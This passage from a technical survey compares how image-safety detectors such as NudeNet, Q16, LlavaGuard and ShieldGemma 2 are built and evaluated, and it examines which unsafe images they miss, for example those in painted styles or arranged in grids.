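### The same prompts under other rules

I2P remains a standard test, but its scores no longer always mean the same thing. In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) retrained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with reinforcement learning and ran NudeNet, with a threshold of 0.6, on images made from the I2P prompts. They counted exposed body parts instead of images, finding 646 for the unmodified generator and 31 and 15 for two versions of their method. One image can show several exposed body parts, so these counts cannot be converted into the percentages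 reported in 2023.

The choice of body parts also affects the count. Schramowski and colleagues counted only genitalia. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) counts male and female genitalia and breasts on I2P, and adds buttocks and anuses on other prompt sets. Kumar and colleagues include feet, bellies and armpits, as does *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026). The table below adds up Kumar and colleagues' published counts under four such lists of body parts. UCE edits the generator's weights directly. The last column is the version of SafeDiffusion-R1 that scored 31.

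| Exposed parts counted | Unmodified | SLD, medium | UCE | SafeDiffusion-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genitalia | 31 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Genitalia and breasts | 260 | 69 | 55 | 4 |
| The same and buttocks | 304 | 72 | 62 | 4 |
| The same and feet, bellies, armpits | 646 | 212 | 182 | 31 |

More than half of the 646 detections are feet, bellies and armpits, and fewer than 5% are genitalia. UCE leaves fewer detections than SLD on the three longer lists but more on genitalia alone (9 against 4), although both counts are small. SafeDiffusion-R1 leaves 31 detections, of which 27 are feet, bellies or armpits, which few policies would forbid.

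Other papers combine the same elements differently. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) generates one image per I2P prompt and counts unsafe images at a threshold of 0.6. Farashah and colleagues also generate one image per prompt but count body parts, and report that eight remain with TEA. In its own nudity tests, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) treats any exposed body part with a score above 0.45 as a detection.

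Scores from Q16 are also hard to compare across papers. Kumar and colleagues report that Q16 flagged 48.9% of the unmodified generator's images on I2P, whereas Q16 and NudeNet together flagged 39% in 2023. Q16 alone can't flag more than both detectors together on the same images, so something else must have changed, perhaps Q16's threshold or the way the images were made. In the same comparison, SLD scored 33.7%, worse than any of its four settings in 2023. SafeDiffusion-R1's best result, 18.07%, therefore isn't directly comparable to the 18% that a negative prompt achieved in the original study.

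Zhang and colleagues measured how often I2P's prompts produce risky images. They took 3,270 of the prompts and generated one image per prompt with each of eight generators, then scored the images with Q16 and LAION's pornography detector. On average, 32.0% of the images counted as risky, and the rate for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 33.6%. Their own prompts reached 74.1%. Like the 39%, these figures include the detectors' errors, so they are not an independent check on it.

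Newer generators also compare differently with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the two prompt sets. Stable Diffusion 3 (32.1%) and FLUX (23.1%) both scored lower than Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, but higher on Zhang and colleagues' prompts (78.5% and 75.8%, against 69.0%). Prompt selection may explain much of this difference. I2P's prompts came from pictures that matched an unsafe search term and were made by early versions of Stable Diffusion, so they partly reflect what those versions tended to produce. Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts that had produced risky images in Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.

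### Checking the scores against people

Schramowski and colleagues' user studies asked people about image quality and fit to the prompt, not whether the images were inappropriate. Later researchers who distrusted NudeNet have mostly added another model. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* mentions NudeNet's possible biases and false positives and uses a VLM to rate each image's safety from 1 to 5. *CGCE* (2025) uses GPT-4o mini as the judge in its second evaluation, which it describes as "human-aligned".

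Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, found that NudeNet often flagged censored or non-explicit pictures, so they replaced it with an evaluator based on LlavaGuard. This choice affects their results because their method sometimes blurs the body instead of clothing it. After they had removed Taylor Swift from a generator, a celebrity detector still identified her in eight images made with three kinds of hostile prompt. The researchers looked at all eight and found no recognisable likeness, but kept the automatic figures in their results. Checking flagged images by eye takes little time when a method works well, because there are few of them, but it cannot reveal what the detector missed.

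*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* compares old and new judges on the same pictures. The researchers used the 60 I2P prompts with the highest Q16 scores in each category. On the self-harm prompts, SLD's maximum setting had the lowest Q16 flag rate of any method, 13.3%, which would normally make it the safest. But Qwen3-VL, the VLM they preferred as a judge, put only 5% of SLD's images in its two acceptable classes, "safe" and "partial". The other 95% were either full violations, which Q16 would mostly have missed, or pictures with no people or other content related to self-harm. Passing the second kind would be correct, but those pictures might be of little use to someone who had asked for a portrait.

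To test Qwen3-VL itself, the researchers asked 20 volunteers to sort 400 generated images into the same four classes: safe, partial violation, full violation and not relevant. They kept the 328 images with at least three votes and compared the majority's choice with the model's. The two agreed on 62.2% of the images, or 82.6% when "safe" and "partial violation" counted as one class. With those two classes merged, agreement ranged from 93.0% for sexual content to 70.0% for harassment.

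Qwen3-VL was much stricter than the volunteers about full violations. The volunteers put 34 images (10%) in that class and Qwen3-VL put 85 (26%), including 32 of the volunteers' 34. Its recall was therefore 94%, but it also flagged 53 of the other 294 images, a false positive rate of 18%. That is twice the rate that Schramowski and colleagues reported for Q16 and NudeNet, although the images and the definition of a violation were different. The study did not score NudeNet or Q16 against the volunteers' labels, so it does not establish which of the three is closest to human judgement.

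## How do vision-language models judge images, and how was ShieldGemma 2 built?

A VLM such as Qwen3-VL receives the policy as text along with each image, whereas in Q16 or NudeNet the policy is implicit in the weights. In LLaVA, an open VLM that several detectors build on, CLIP's image encoder divides the picture into small patches and produces an embedding for each one. Another network converts these into the same format as word embeddings, and a language model then processes the patches and the written policy as one sequence. It outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Separate patch embeddings preserve details that a single embedding of the whole picture would blur, but anything the image encoder fails to capture is still lost.

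### Asking a general-purpose model

For UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues used three general VLMs as detectors: LLaVA, InstructBLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4V. They tried three prompts on every image. The first asked only for a verdict of safe or unsafe, the second added a definition of unsafe content, and the third also told the model to forget its own definition. The answers were often long sentences, so a smaller language model sorted them into "safe", "unsafe" and "uncertain". A refusal counted as "unsafe", and the final verdict was the majority of the three results.

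GPT-4V's F1 varied with the wording of the prompt, from 61% with the first to 68% with the second and 71% with the third. Without a definition, it presumably applied the standards it had learned in training, which did not match the benchmark's. The two open models reached 55% and 56% overall.

GPT-4V cost about $20 and took 50 minutes per 1,000 images. At that price, checking the 5.85 billion images in LAION-5B would have cost about $117 million. Newer models are faster. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured about one second per decision for GPT-5.4 in *PolicyShiftGuard*, compared with three for GPT-4V.

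Open models are cheaper to run, but a policy in the prompt may have little effect on them. In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) gave a detailed policy to a later LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters, which flagged only 29% of the unsafe test images. When the researchers rewrote the policy to permit what an image showed, the model's output mostly stayed the same. The model described the images correctly, so its weakness was in applying the rules.

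### Training a model to apply a policy

Helff and colleagues trained the detector LlavaGuard to correct this. Its default policy has nine categories, from hate to disasters, and lists what an image "should not" and "can" contain for each. For example, the weapons and drugs category prohibits promoting alcohol but permits weapons in a legal and safe setting. An operator can move an item from one list to the other or declare a whole category permitted.

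The images came from web searches and from SMID, the collection used to build Q16. SMID has few images in some categories, such as self-harm and animal cruelty, so the researchers added more until every category had at least 100. They labelled each image by hand with a category and one of four safety levels, from "highly unsafe" to "generally safe".

To teach the model that the verdict depends on the policy, they added copies of the samples with altered policies. In some copies, the policy permits the category that an unsafe image violates, so the correct answer becomes "safe". In others, it permits up to three unrelated categories, so the answer stays "unsafe". Without the second kind, the model could learn to answer "safe" whenever the prompt contained an exemption. Altered policies account for 2,224 of the 5,466 samples.

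Each sample also has a rationale written by a VLM. When the VLM had to justify its own verdicts, it often failed to follow the policy, so the researchers supplied the correct rating and category and had it write only the rationale. LlavaGuard learned to output the rating, then the category, then the rationale. Because it generates text in that order, the rationale cannot influence the rating. The rationale can help a moderator check a verdict, but it does not show how the model reached that verdict.

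Training took less than four hours on five data-centre processors. On 824 held-out samples, the larger LlavaGuard model caught 91% of the unsafe images with a precision of 88%, while GPT-4o caught 56% with a precision of 81%. In ImageNet, LlavaGuard flagged about 20,000 images, half as many as Q16. LlavaGuard assigned 36,000 images to the weapons and drugs category but rated only 11,000 of them unsafe. Helff and colleagues inspected the images Q16 flagged and found that it did not separate harmless pictures of weapons from the rest.

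The held-out samples came from the same collection and annotators as the training data, which favours LlavaGuard. This can make a large difference. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested QwenGuard-7B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on LlavaGuard's data. It scored 85% on LlavaGuard's test set but only 44% on UnsafeBench, about the same as the 42% of a Qwen model without safety training. It had also lost some general ability. When the researchers asked it a multiple-choice question about how many cars were approaching, it returned a safety assessment of the street.

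QwenGuard learned by imitating fixed example answers. Piao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the same data instead, in which the model writes its own answer and receives a reward when its verdict matches the label. Their model scored 72% on LlavaGuard's test set and 62% on UnsafeBench. Much of QwenGuard's narrowness therefore came from its training method.

Qu and colleagues trained their own detector, PerspectiveVision, by fine-tuning LLaVA on 80% of UnsafeBench. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them:

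new weights = W + BA

Here B and A are narrow matrices whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, but B and A together contain only 65,536 if the narrow side of each is eight numbers long. Training therefore takes far fewer computing resources.

The prompt lists the categories of unsafe content. The researchers randomly removed categories that did not apply to the image and shuffled the others, so that the model could not rely on a fixed list. They also made some samples that listed only categories an unsafe image did not violate, and changed the answer to "safe". This serves the same purpose as LlavaGuard's altered policies.

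They compared PerspectiveVision with simpler detectors that they trained on the same images. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Detector | Held-out UnsafeBench images | Average of five other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifiers on CLIP | 85.9 | 75.2 |
| Learned prompts on CLIP | 68.7 | 80.2 |
| PerspectiveVision | 84.4 | 83.6 |
| GPT-4V, no fine-tuning | 71.7 | 83.0 |

A VLM with billions of parameters did no better than linear classifiers on images like those in the training data. It handled unfamiliar datasets better on average, but its F1 varied widely between datasets, with 98.6% on a nudity dataset and 55.7% on SMID.

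### ShieldGemma 2's training data

Wenjun Zeng and the rest of Google's ShieldGemma Team built ShieldGemma 2 from Gemma 3 4B, an open VLM with 4 billion parameters that could already follow instructions. They trained it only on its three default policies. They used more than 150,000 images, labelled mostly by other models, whereas Helff and colleagues had labelled a few thousand by hand.

About 10,000 images per policy are synthetic. According to *ShieldGemma 2*, a generator produced a tree of topics for each policy, with broad topics branching into narrower ones, and similar trees for context, region, demographic group and image style. It then combined one end point from each tree into a prompt. For example, "terrorism", "arms and ammunition", "social media", "Africa" and "Pointillism" produced a prompt for a pointillist painting of a man firing a rifle into a market in Marrakech. Google's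 Imagen models turned the prompts into images. Ten options in each of four trees would give 10,000 combinations, including many that a web search would rarely find. Varying the style separately from the topic also makes the detector less likely to learn a false rule, such as that paintings are always safe.

Another 120,000 images came from WebLI, Google's collection of about 10 billion captioned web images. The team took a large random sample and ran a text classifier on the captions. It kept images whose captions scored at least a 10% probability of a violation in any category, then chose the final set from these at random. The low threshold lets in many harmless images with suggestive captions, which are useful for teaching a detector what not to flag. But filtering by caption tends to exclude unsafe images with innocent captions. These are the images for which an image detector matters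 most, because a text filter would miss them.

The third source was a set of borderline cases. The team looked for image prompts on which ShieldGemma 1, its earlier text-only detector, disagreed with a much larger Gemini-based judge, including both false alarms and misses, and generated images from them. These prompts were hard to judge as text, but the resulting images were not necessarily hard to judge by eye.

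Gemini 2 Flash then labelled the training images. Its instructions contained the policies and a few worked examples, and divided each decision into smaller questions. The ShieldGemma Team's *ShieldGemma* (2024) reports that for ShieldGemma 1, three people rated each example and the majority decided the label. Automatic labels are cheap, and the team can produce new ones quickly when a policy changes, but the detector learns the labeller's mistakes, as with NudeNet's automatic labels.

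Later projects have tried to reduce this risk. For Ant Group's *SingGuard* (2026), several models labelled each unlabelled or difficult sample, and the developers kept it only if the models agreed. On a set that people had also labelled, the automatic safe/unsafe labels were right more than 90% of the time. Song and colleagues had three VLMs record facts about an image, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting, and a program applied the policy to the majority's answers. When a label is wrong, a person can trace the mistake to a particular fact or rule. Agreement between models is still weak evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

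In half of the training examples, the correct output was only "Yes" or "No", answering whether the image violated the policy. In the other half, it was a label with a short reason, which a separate language model had condensed from Gemini's longer reasoning. The instructions also required the model to follow the policy's exact wording and not interpret beyond it. Training ran for 4,000 steps of 64 examples each.

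The ShieldGemma 2 team hoped that learning to give reasons would improve the model's verdicts, but it did not report a version trained without reasons. In experiments by Song and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to answer directly had an average F1 of 72.9%, compared with 64.0% for one that learned to reason first. This result may not apply to ShieldGemma 2, which does not have to write a reason before its score is calculated.

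### Turning "Yes" and "No" into a score

ShieldGemma 2's score uses only the log-likelihoods of two tokens, LL(Yes) and LL(No). A log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a token. The formula is the same as for ShieldGemma 1:

score = (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

The temperature T controls how extreme the scores are, and the constant α allows for uncertainty. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" a probability of 0.3.

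| T | α | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.1 | (0.7 + 0.1) / (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.2) | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | √0.7 / (√0.7 + √0.3) | 0.60 |

The square roots appear because halving a logarithm is the same as taking the square root of the number. Raising T or α moves the score towards 0.5 but never past it, so neither changes how an image is classified at a threshold of 0.5. When α is 0, changing T spreads the scores out or squeezes them together but keeps their ranking the same, so the detector gets no better at separating safe from unsafe images.

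The constant α has more effect when the model gives most of the probability to tokens other than "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.07 and "No" 0.03, the score is 0.70 without α but 0.57 with an α of 0.1. The less confident score makes sense because the model was likely to produce something other than a verdict. The ShieldGemma Team used T = 1 and α = 0 when it tested the first ShieldGemma.

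With a score, an operator can automatically block an image rated 0.99 and send one rated 0.51 to a human reviewer, whereas a plain "Yes" would treat both the same. Each policy can also have its own threshold, so a game company might tolerate more violence than nudity. Operators need labelled images from their own service to choose thresholds well, because a score of 0.7 does not guarantee that 70% of images with that score break the policy.

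Each request covers one policy, so applying all three takes three requests. Most of the input is the same each time, so the team recommends storing and reusing the shared computation. VLMs can be slow. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) compared the speed of several detectors on the same graphics card. NudeNet took 0.035 seconds per image, ShieldGemma 2 took 1.1 and LlavaGuard, which writes out a rationale, took 4.1. Speed also depends on the set-up, and Song and colleagues measured only 0.13 seconds for ShieldGemma 2.

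### Google's own tests

The team compared ShieldGemma 2 with the original Gemma 3, GPT-4o mini and LlavaGuard on about 500 synthetic images per policy. It tested LlavaGuard with both Google's policies and LlavaGuard's own. The table gives F1 in percent. The last column is the score a program would get by flagging every image, calculated from the share of unsafe images in each set.

| Policy | ShieldGemma 2 | Gemma 3 | GPT-4o mini | LlavaGuard, Google's policy | LlavaGuard, own policy | Flag everything |
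|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 88.6 | 82.5 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 63.0 | 56.1 |
| Danger | 93.7 | 84.2 | 91.0 | 85.8 | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| Violence | 85.0 | 80.1 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 53.8 | 48.5 |

ShieldGemma 2 scored best on all three policies. Its highest score, on the danger set, is less impressive because two-thirds of those images are unsafe, so flagging every image would score 80.2%. The violence results are more informative. GPT-4o mini caught every unsafe image but had a precision of only 40%, while ShieldGemma 2 caught 90% with a precision of 80%. Gemma 3 also did well without ShieldGemma 2's special training, which added between 5 and 10 points.

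The team used the best threshold for ShieldGemma 2 and Gemma 3. This choice explains little of ShieldGemma 2's lead, because using its "Yes" or "No" answer directly lowered its F1 by only 0.8%. GPT-4o mini might have gained more from a stricter threshold, given how many safe images it flagged. But ShieldGemma 2 also led GPT-4o mini by 12.9% on the area under the precision-recall curve, which accounts for all thresholds.

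Removing the borderline images from training lowered F1 by 2.4 points for danger and 2.7 for violence, and made no difference for sexual content. Including them mainly improved precision. On the danger set, the published percentages correspond to about 14 false alarms with the borderline images and 27 without them. Training on borderline images probably helps, but the evidence is based on a dozen or so images per policy.

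A larger problem is that the test images came from the same kind of pipeline as the synthetic training images. ShieldGemma 2 had been trained on similar topics and styles, while the models it was compared with had not. If the pipeline never produces some kind of violent image, that kind will be missing from both the training data and the test, so the test results will not reflect the gap.

The competing detectors were also scored against Google's definition of a violation. Using its own policy, LlavaGuard flagged every image in the danger set, including the one-third that Google considered safe. Some of those verdicts may have been correct under LlavaGuard's rules, which are broad. In one of its sample rationales, a picture of a person holding a bottle of alcohol counts as a violation. The comparison is useful for enforcing Google's policies, but it does not establish which detector is better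 in general.

To test ShieldGemma 2 on an external benchmark, the team relabelled images from the sexual, violence and self-harm categories of UnsafeBench under its own three policies, treating self-harm as danger. This left 603 real and generated images, far fewer of which counted as unsafe than under the original labels. ShieldGemma 2's F1 for sexual content was 64.2%, ahead of GPT-4o mini (57.1%), Gemma 3 (50.4%) and LlavaGuard (42.1% with Google's policy).

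That is 24 points lower than on the internal test. A smaller share of unsafe images could explain the drop, because it lowers F1 even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. With its recall and false positive rate from the internal test, ShieldGemma 2 would have an F1 of 64% on a collection in which about 8% of images were unsafe. Harder images could also explain the drop, and F1 alone is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

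For danger and violence, so few unsafe images remained that the team mainly reported the share of safe images that each detector passed. On violence, ShieldGemma 2 passed 95.9% and GPT-4o mini passed 62.5%. On danger, ShieldGemma 2 passed 88.7%, slightly less than GPT-4o mini (92.3%) and Gemma 3 (93.8%), but it caught all the unsafe images. The other two each caught 80%, which could mean as few as four out of five images.

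### Known limits and independent tests

The ShieldGemma Team lists three limits. ShieldGemma 2 isn't designed to catch images that are harmful only because of the text they contain, such as an ordinary portrait with a threat written across it. It judges one image at a time and cannot take a conversation into account. It accepts policies that users write, but the team did not fine-tune it for any policies beyond the original three.

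Piao and colleagues' results suggest that the last limit is serious. They tested ShieldGemma 2 on UnsafeBench with the original labels and put OpenAI's content policy in the prompt. Its F1 score was 72.9% for sexual content, 57.5% for violence and 15.0% for self-harm. The self-harm score may be so low because Google's danger policy concerns images that encourage or explain such acts, and ShieldGemma 2 may have kept applying that policy despite the new prompt. Its F1 over all nine categories tested was 47.3%, lower than the 56.5% of GLM-4V-9B, a general VLM without safety training. Song and colleagues report the same 47.3%, so they may not have measured it separately. On Song and colleagues' own benchmark, where the correct verdict depends on the policy, ShieldGemma 2 was right 50.8% of the time.

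Panchal and colleagues, who work for a company with a competing product, tested ShieldGemma 2 on 1,054 images from UnsafeBench's sexual category. It caught 93.6% of the unsafe images with a precision of 65.0%, for an F1 of 76.7%. Flagging every image would have given an F1 of 78.6%, because 683 of them were unsafe, so the model's higher score here than Google's 64.2% doesn't show that it performed better.

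They also tried to measure the weakness with text, using 257 images from the same set that contained writing. They report that ShieldGemma 2 caught only 40% of the unsafe ones, which means it missed 93. But according to their figures for the full set, it missed only about 44 in total. The two numbers cannot both be right, so the study does not show how much text in images matters.

*Going PLACES* (2026) tested ShieldGemma 2 on images from a project in which people in the Global South tried to make image generators produce harmful content. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector passed 55.5% of the images they submitted. It detected violent images most easily and sexually explicit ones least easily, the reverse of Piao and colleagues' ranking. The participants' idea of harm was broader than Google's three policies, so some of the images it passed were not errors by Google's standards. Still, an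 operator in those countries would need other checks alongside a detector that passes more than half of what local people consider harmful.

Two detectors can also report similar totals while flagging mostly different images. For *No Safe Dose* (2026), researchers ran several detectors on the same 7.94 million training images. LlavaGuard flagged 1.21% of them and ShieldGemma 1.72%. ShieldGemma passed 98.8% of the images that LlavaGuard had passed. These percentages imply that only about 43,000 images were flagged by both, less than half of LlavaGuard's selection and about a third of ShieldGemma's. A developer who cleaned a dataset with either one would leave in tens of thousands of images that the other considers unsafe.

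## Which unsafe images do detectors miss?

Developers still test newer detectors on UnsafeBench, which Qu and colleagues first posted in 2024 and published in 2025. Its results combine several kinds of failure. Some detectors never learned a category of harm, while others learned it but fail on unfamiliar-looking images. Other failures are unavoidable because the harm depends on something the image does not show.

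### Ten thousand labelled pictures

Qu and colleagues compiled 158 search terms from phrases in OpenAI's definitions of its eleven categories and examples added by a language model. They searched LAION-5B for pictures from the web and Lexica for generated ones. Two of the researchers labelled each of the 12,932 results as safe, unsafe or unusable, and a third voted when they disagreed. Dropping the 2,786 unusable images, such as blurred ones, left 10,146, of which 4,048 were unsafe.

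The annotators' agreement was 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Given the final mix of labels, annotators would agree about 37% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.47 means they agreed on roughly 66% of the images. Some of a detector's "misses" are therefore images that one of the annotators would also have labeled safe.

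The team tested five older detectors and three VLMs. They scored each detector only on the categories it was meant to cover, which they worked out from its documentation and training data. They assumed the VLMs covered all eleven categories. Q16 covers nine and MultiHeaded five, while the Stable Diffusion checker, LAION's detector and NudeNet deal almost entirely with sexual content.

The table gives F1 scores for the two detectors with the widest coverage of their kind. The "flag everything" column again shows the score for calling every picture unsafe.

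| Category | Unsafe images | Flag everything | Q16 | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 160 of 990 | 0.278 | 0.533 | 0.423 |
| Harassment | 209 of 933 | 0.366 | 0.475 | 0.681 |
| Violence | 406 of 960 | 0.594 | 0.648 | 0.738 |
| Self-harm | 185 of 994 | 0.314 | 0.483 | 0.590 |
| Sexual content | 683 of 1,054 | 0.786 | – | 0.847 |
| Shocking images | 594 of 1,151 | 0.681 | 0.784 | 0.839 |
| Illegal activity | 448 of 859 | 0.686 | 0.571 | 0.780 |
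| Deception | 281 of 809 | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.673 |
| Politics | 487 of 831 | 0.739 | 0.482 | 0.780 |
| Health | 279 of 769 | 0.532 | 0.498 | 0.492 |
| Spam | 316 of 796 | 0.568 | – | 0.537 |

GPT-4V had the best overall F1, 0.709, ahead of the 0.665 that Q16 and NudeNet reached together on the categories they cover. Flagging every image as unsafe would score 0.570 overall, slightly more than LLaVA (0.549) and InstructBLIP (0.559). On sexual content, it would score 0.786, more than NudeNet's 0.624. These detectors are still more useful than flagging everything, which would block every safe image, but F1 scores depend heavily on the mix of safe and unsafe images in the test set.

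The ratio of safe to unsafe images affects F1 most for hate, where the best detector, Q16, scored only 0.533. GPT-4V missed only 14.4% of the hateful images, but its F1 is low because it also flagged 42.5% of the safe ones, which outnumber the hateful ones by five to one. Q16 missed 30.6% and wrongly flagged 16.6%. If 40% of the images had been hateful, matching the share of unsafe images in the whole benchmark, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 0.69 for GPT-4V and 0.71 for Q16, close to GPT-4V's overall score. Qu and colleagues instead treat the low scores as a sign that hateful images are especially hard to detect.

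Both detectors still missed some well-known extremist symbols, including a swastika tattoo and the "Happy Merchant", an antisemitic caricature common on the forum 4chan. The researchers counted 58 hateful images that both had missed, but these cannot all come from the hate category, where GPT-4V's error rate implies only about 23 misses.

### Newer detectors on six tests

Ant Group's *SingGuard* compares 15 models on images without accompanying text, using UnsafeBench and five narrower sets covering pornography, hateful memes, weapons, crime scenes and violence. The table shows F1 for seven of the models.

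| Model | UnsafeBench | Pornography | Hateful memes | Weapons | Crime scenes | Violence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-4B | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
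| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| LlamaGuard3-Vision | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.47 |

SingGuard has the highest average, but its developers tested it themselves and had trained it on UnsafeBench's training images, among others. As far as is publicly known, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were not trained on those images, and OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

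All 15 models did worse on UnsafeBench than on hateful memes, although the paper describes memes as the hardest test for every model. It also reports that no model scored above 0.87 on memes, but its table lists GPT-5.1 at 0.878 and Gemini 3 Pro at 0.872.

GPT-5.1 scored only 0.54 on UnsafeBench, even though the much older GPT-4V had scored 0.71, most likely because the two models applied different rules. Qu and colleagues gave GPT-4V the definition of the relevant category in two of their three prompts, and UnsafeBench follows an OpenAI policy under which pictures of politicians, ballot boxes or medical treatment could count as unsafe. A model applying a more typical policy would label many of these pictures safe.

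The same caution applies to LlamaGuard3-Vision, whose F1 on weapons was 0.0025. Meta built it to check conversations about images, so a photograph of a gun with no conversation around it may not break the model's own policy, even though the test counts it as unsafe. The detector still finds almost none of the gun pictures an operator might want to block.

### Categories the detector never learned

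Zhang and colleagues tested Q16 and other detectors on confirmed risky images, and their results are the clearest evidence of missing categories. The table gives recall in percent. The last two columns are both for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small VLM. In one, its prompt contained a general definition of each category. In the other, its prompt described the risky element to look for, using a description that people wrote after viewing images generated from the same prompt as the test image.

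| Content | LAION's detector | Q16 | VLM, definition | VLM, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.8 | 10.5 | 97.4 | 95.2 |
| Weapons and conflict | 2.6 | 79.2 | 77.2 | 96.2 |
| Illegal trade | 22.7 | 21.4 | 2.4 | 86.0 |
| Company logos | 0.3 | 0.2 | 63.6 | 95.2 |
| Political figures | 0.1 | 32.8 | 96.7 | 96.1 |

LAION's detector catches pornography much better than weapons, and Q16 does nearly the reverse, as their training data would suggest. Neither was trained to detect logos, and together they would still miss nearly all of them.

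A VLM is trained on far more kinds of picture, but it can still fail to connect a rule with what an image shows. The Qwen model caught 2.4% of the images of illegal trade when given only a definition, and 86.0% when given a description of what to look for. It could therefore recognise the relevant objects, but the definition alone was usually not enough for it to classify them as illegal trade. No operator can supply such a description for every new picture, and the test included no safe images, so it does not measure how many false alarms the descriptions would cause. But the result suggests that a policy which lists concrete objects and scenes will catch more unsafe images than one that names only an abstract category.

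Commercial services have similar gaps. *VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three that screen for both pornography and violence (Sightengine, Amazon Rekognition and Microsoft Azure). Each correctly classified 92% to 95% of a pornography test set. The paper also tested them on 300 frames from 15 videos of school bullying, all of which break rules meant to protect children. Sightengine flagged 40.7% of the frames, Amazon 26.7% and Microsoft 6.0%. Bullying often involves a shove or a threatening posture, which is milder than the violence these services look for. Mildness cannot fully explain the misses, because the services also missed between 43% and 63% of the most violent pictures in a set of protest photographs.

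Bao and colleagues also tested their own system, which has a VLM describe the picture and enlarged parts of it before applying a written rule. With GPT-4o as the VLM, it flagged 95.0% of the bullying frames under a rule about violence in schools, but only 67.8% under a general rule about violence. Since the set had no harmless school scenes, a system that flagged every picture of pupils would have done as well. The drop between the two rules is more informative, because the pictures and the model stayed the same.

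### Pictures that look unfamiliar

A detector that covers the right category can still miss an image because the image differs from the training examples in style, layout or subject. In UnsafeBench, the Stable Diffusion checker's F1 score for sexual content fell from 0.833 on real photographs to 0.727 on generated pictures. The score for LAION's detector fell from 0.783 to 0.678, and NudeNet's fell from 0.650 to 0.596.

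The generated set had a smaller share of unsafe pictures than the real set (61% against 69%), which lowers F1 slightly. A detector with a recall of 80% and an FPR of 25% on both sets would have an F1 of 0.84 on the real set and 0.82 on the generated one, so the smaller share doesn't explain most of the checker's drop. MultiHeaded was trained only on generated images, and its F1 rose from 0.692 on real pictures to 0.815 on generated ones, which suggests that training data is a major cause.

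The Stable Diffusion checker has no training images of its own, so its misses need a different explanation. CLIP may place a painting or a digital fantasy scene farther from words such as "nude" than it places a photograph. CLIP's image encoder still seems to retain some information about the nudity. LLaVA uses the same encoder, and its F1 for sexual content rose from 0.674 on real pictures to 0.866 on generated ones.

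Qu and colleagues grouped the missed pictures by their CLIP embeddings and looked at the most typical picture in each group. Two features stood out among the generated ones: nudity or violence in an artistic style, and grids of four or nine small pictures, which is how some image generators present their results.

They then tested both features directly. They took 40 real photographs that the detectors had classified correctly, 20 sexual and 20 violent, and had Stable Diffusion repaint each one "in the style of oil painting" at six strengths. They also made 2×2, 3×3 and 4×4 grid versions of each photograph. They discarded the cases where repainting had changed the content, which left 17 originals and 153 variants. NudeNet and LAION's detector judged the sexual pictures, and Q16 judged the violent ones. In general, the detectors classified fewer pictures correctly as the painted style got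 stronger or the grid got finer.

The sample is small, and the researchers chose originals that the detectors had classified correctly, so accuracy could only stay the same or fall. The steady decline as the changes grew stronger is therefore better evidence than the fact that accuracy fell at all. Images altered to fool the detectors, which this test did not include, are a separate and harder problem.

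Both effects have plausible explanations. A network trained on photographs learns to use cues such as skin texture and natural shading, which brushstrokes replace in a painting. LAION's training set may have made this worse, because its "drawing" class counted as safe and the detector could have learned to treat a painted look as a sign of safety. The set also had an unsafe class for explicit cartoons, but these would not have taught the detector much about oil paintings.

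Arranging pictures in a grid reduces the detail a detector gets about each one. The CLIP model behind Q16 and LAION's detector shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into 256 patches, so each picture in a four-by-four grid gets only 16. If only one picture is unsafe, the 15 harmless ones also influence the single embedding the detector uses. A system can avoid this by cutting the grid apart and checking each picture separately, much as Bao and colleagues enlarge parts of an image.

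If the generator had added nudity to the oil painting of a friend swimming, a detector trained on photographs might have missed it, though it might have caught the same nudity in a realistic picture. People disagree about whether a painted nude should count as unsafe. Qu and colleagues judged pictures by their content regardless of form, but a museum would need a different rule.

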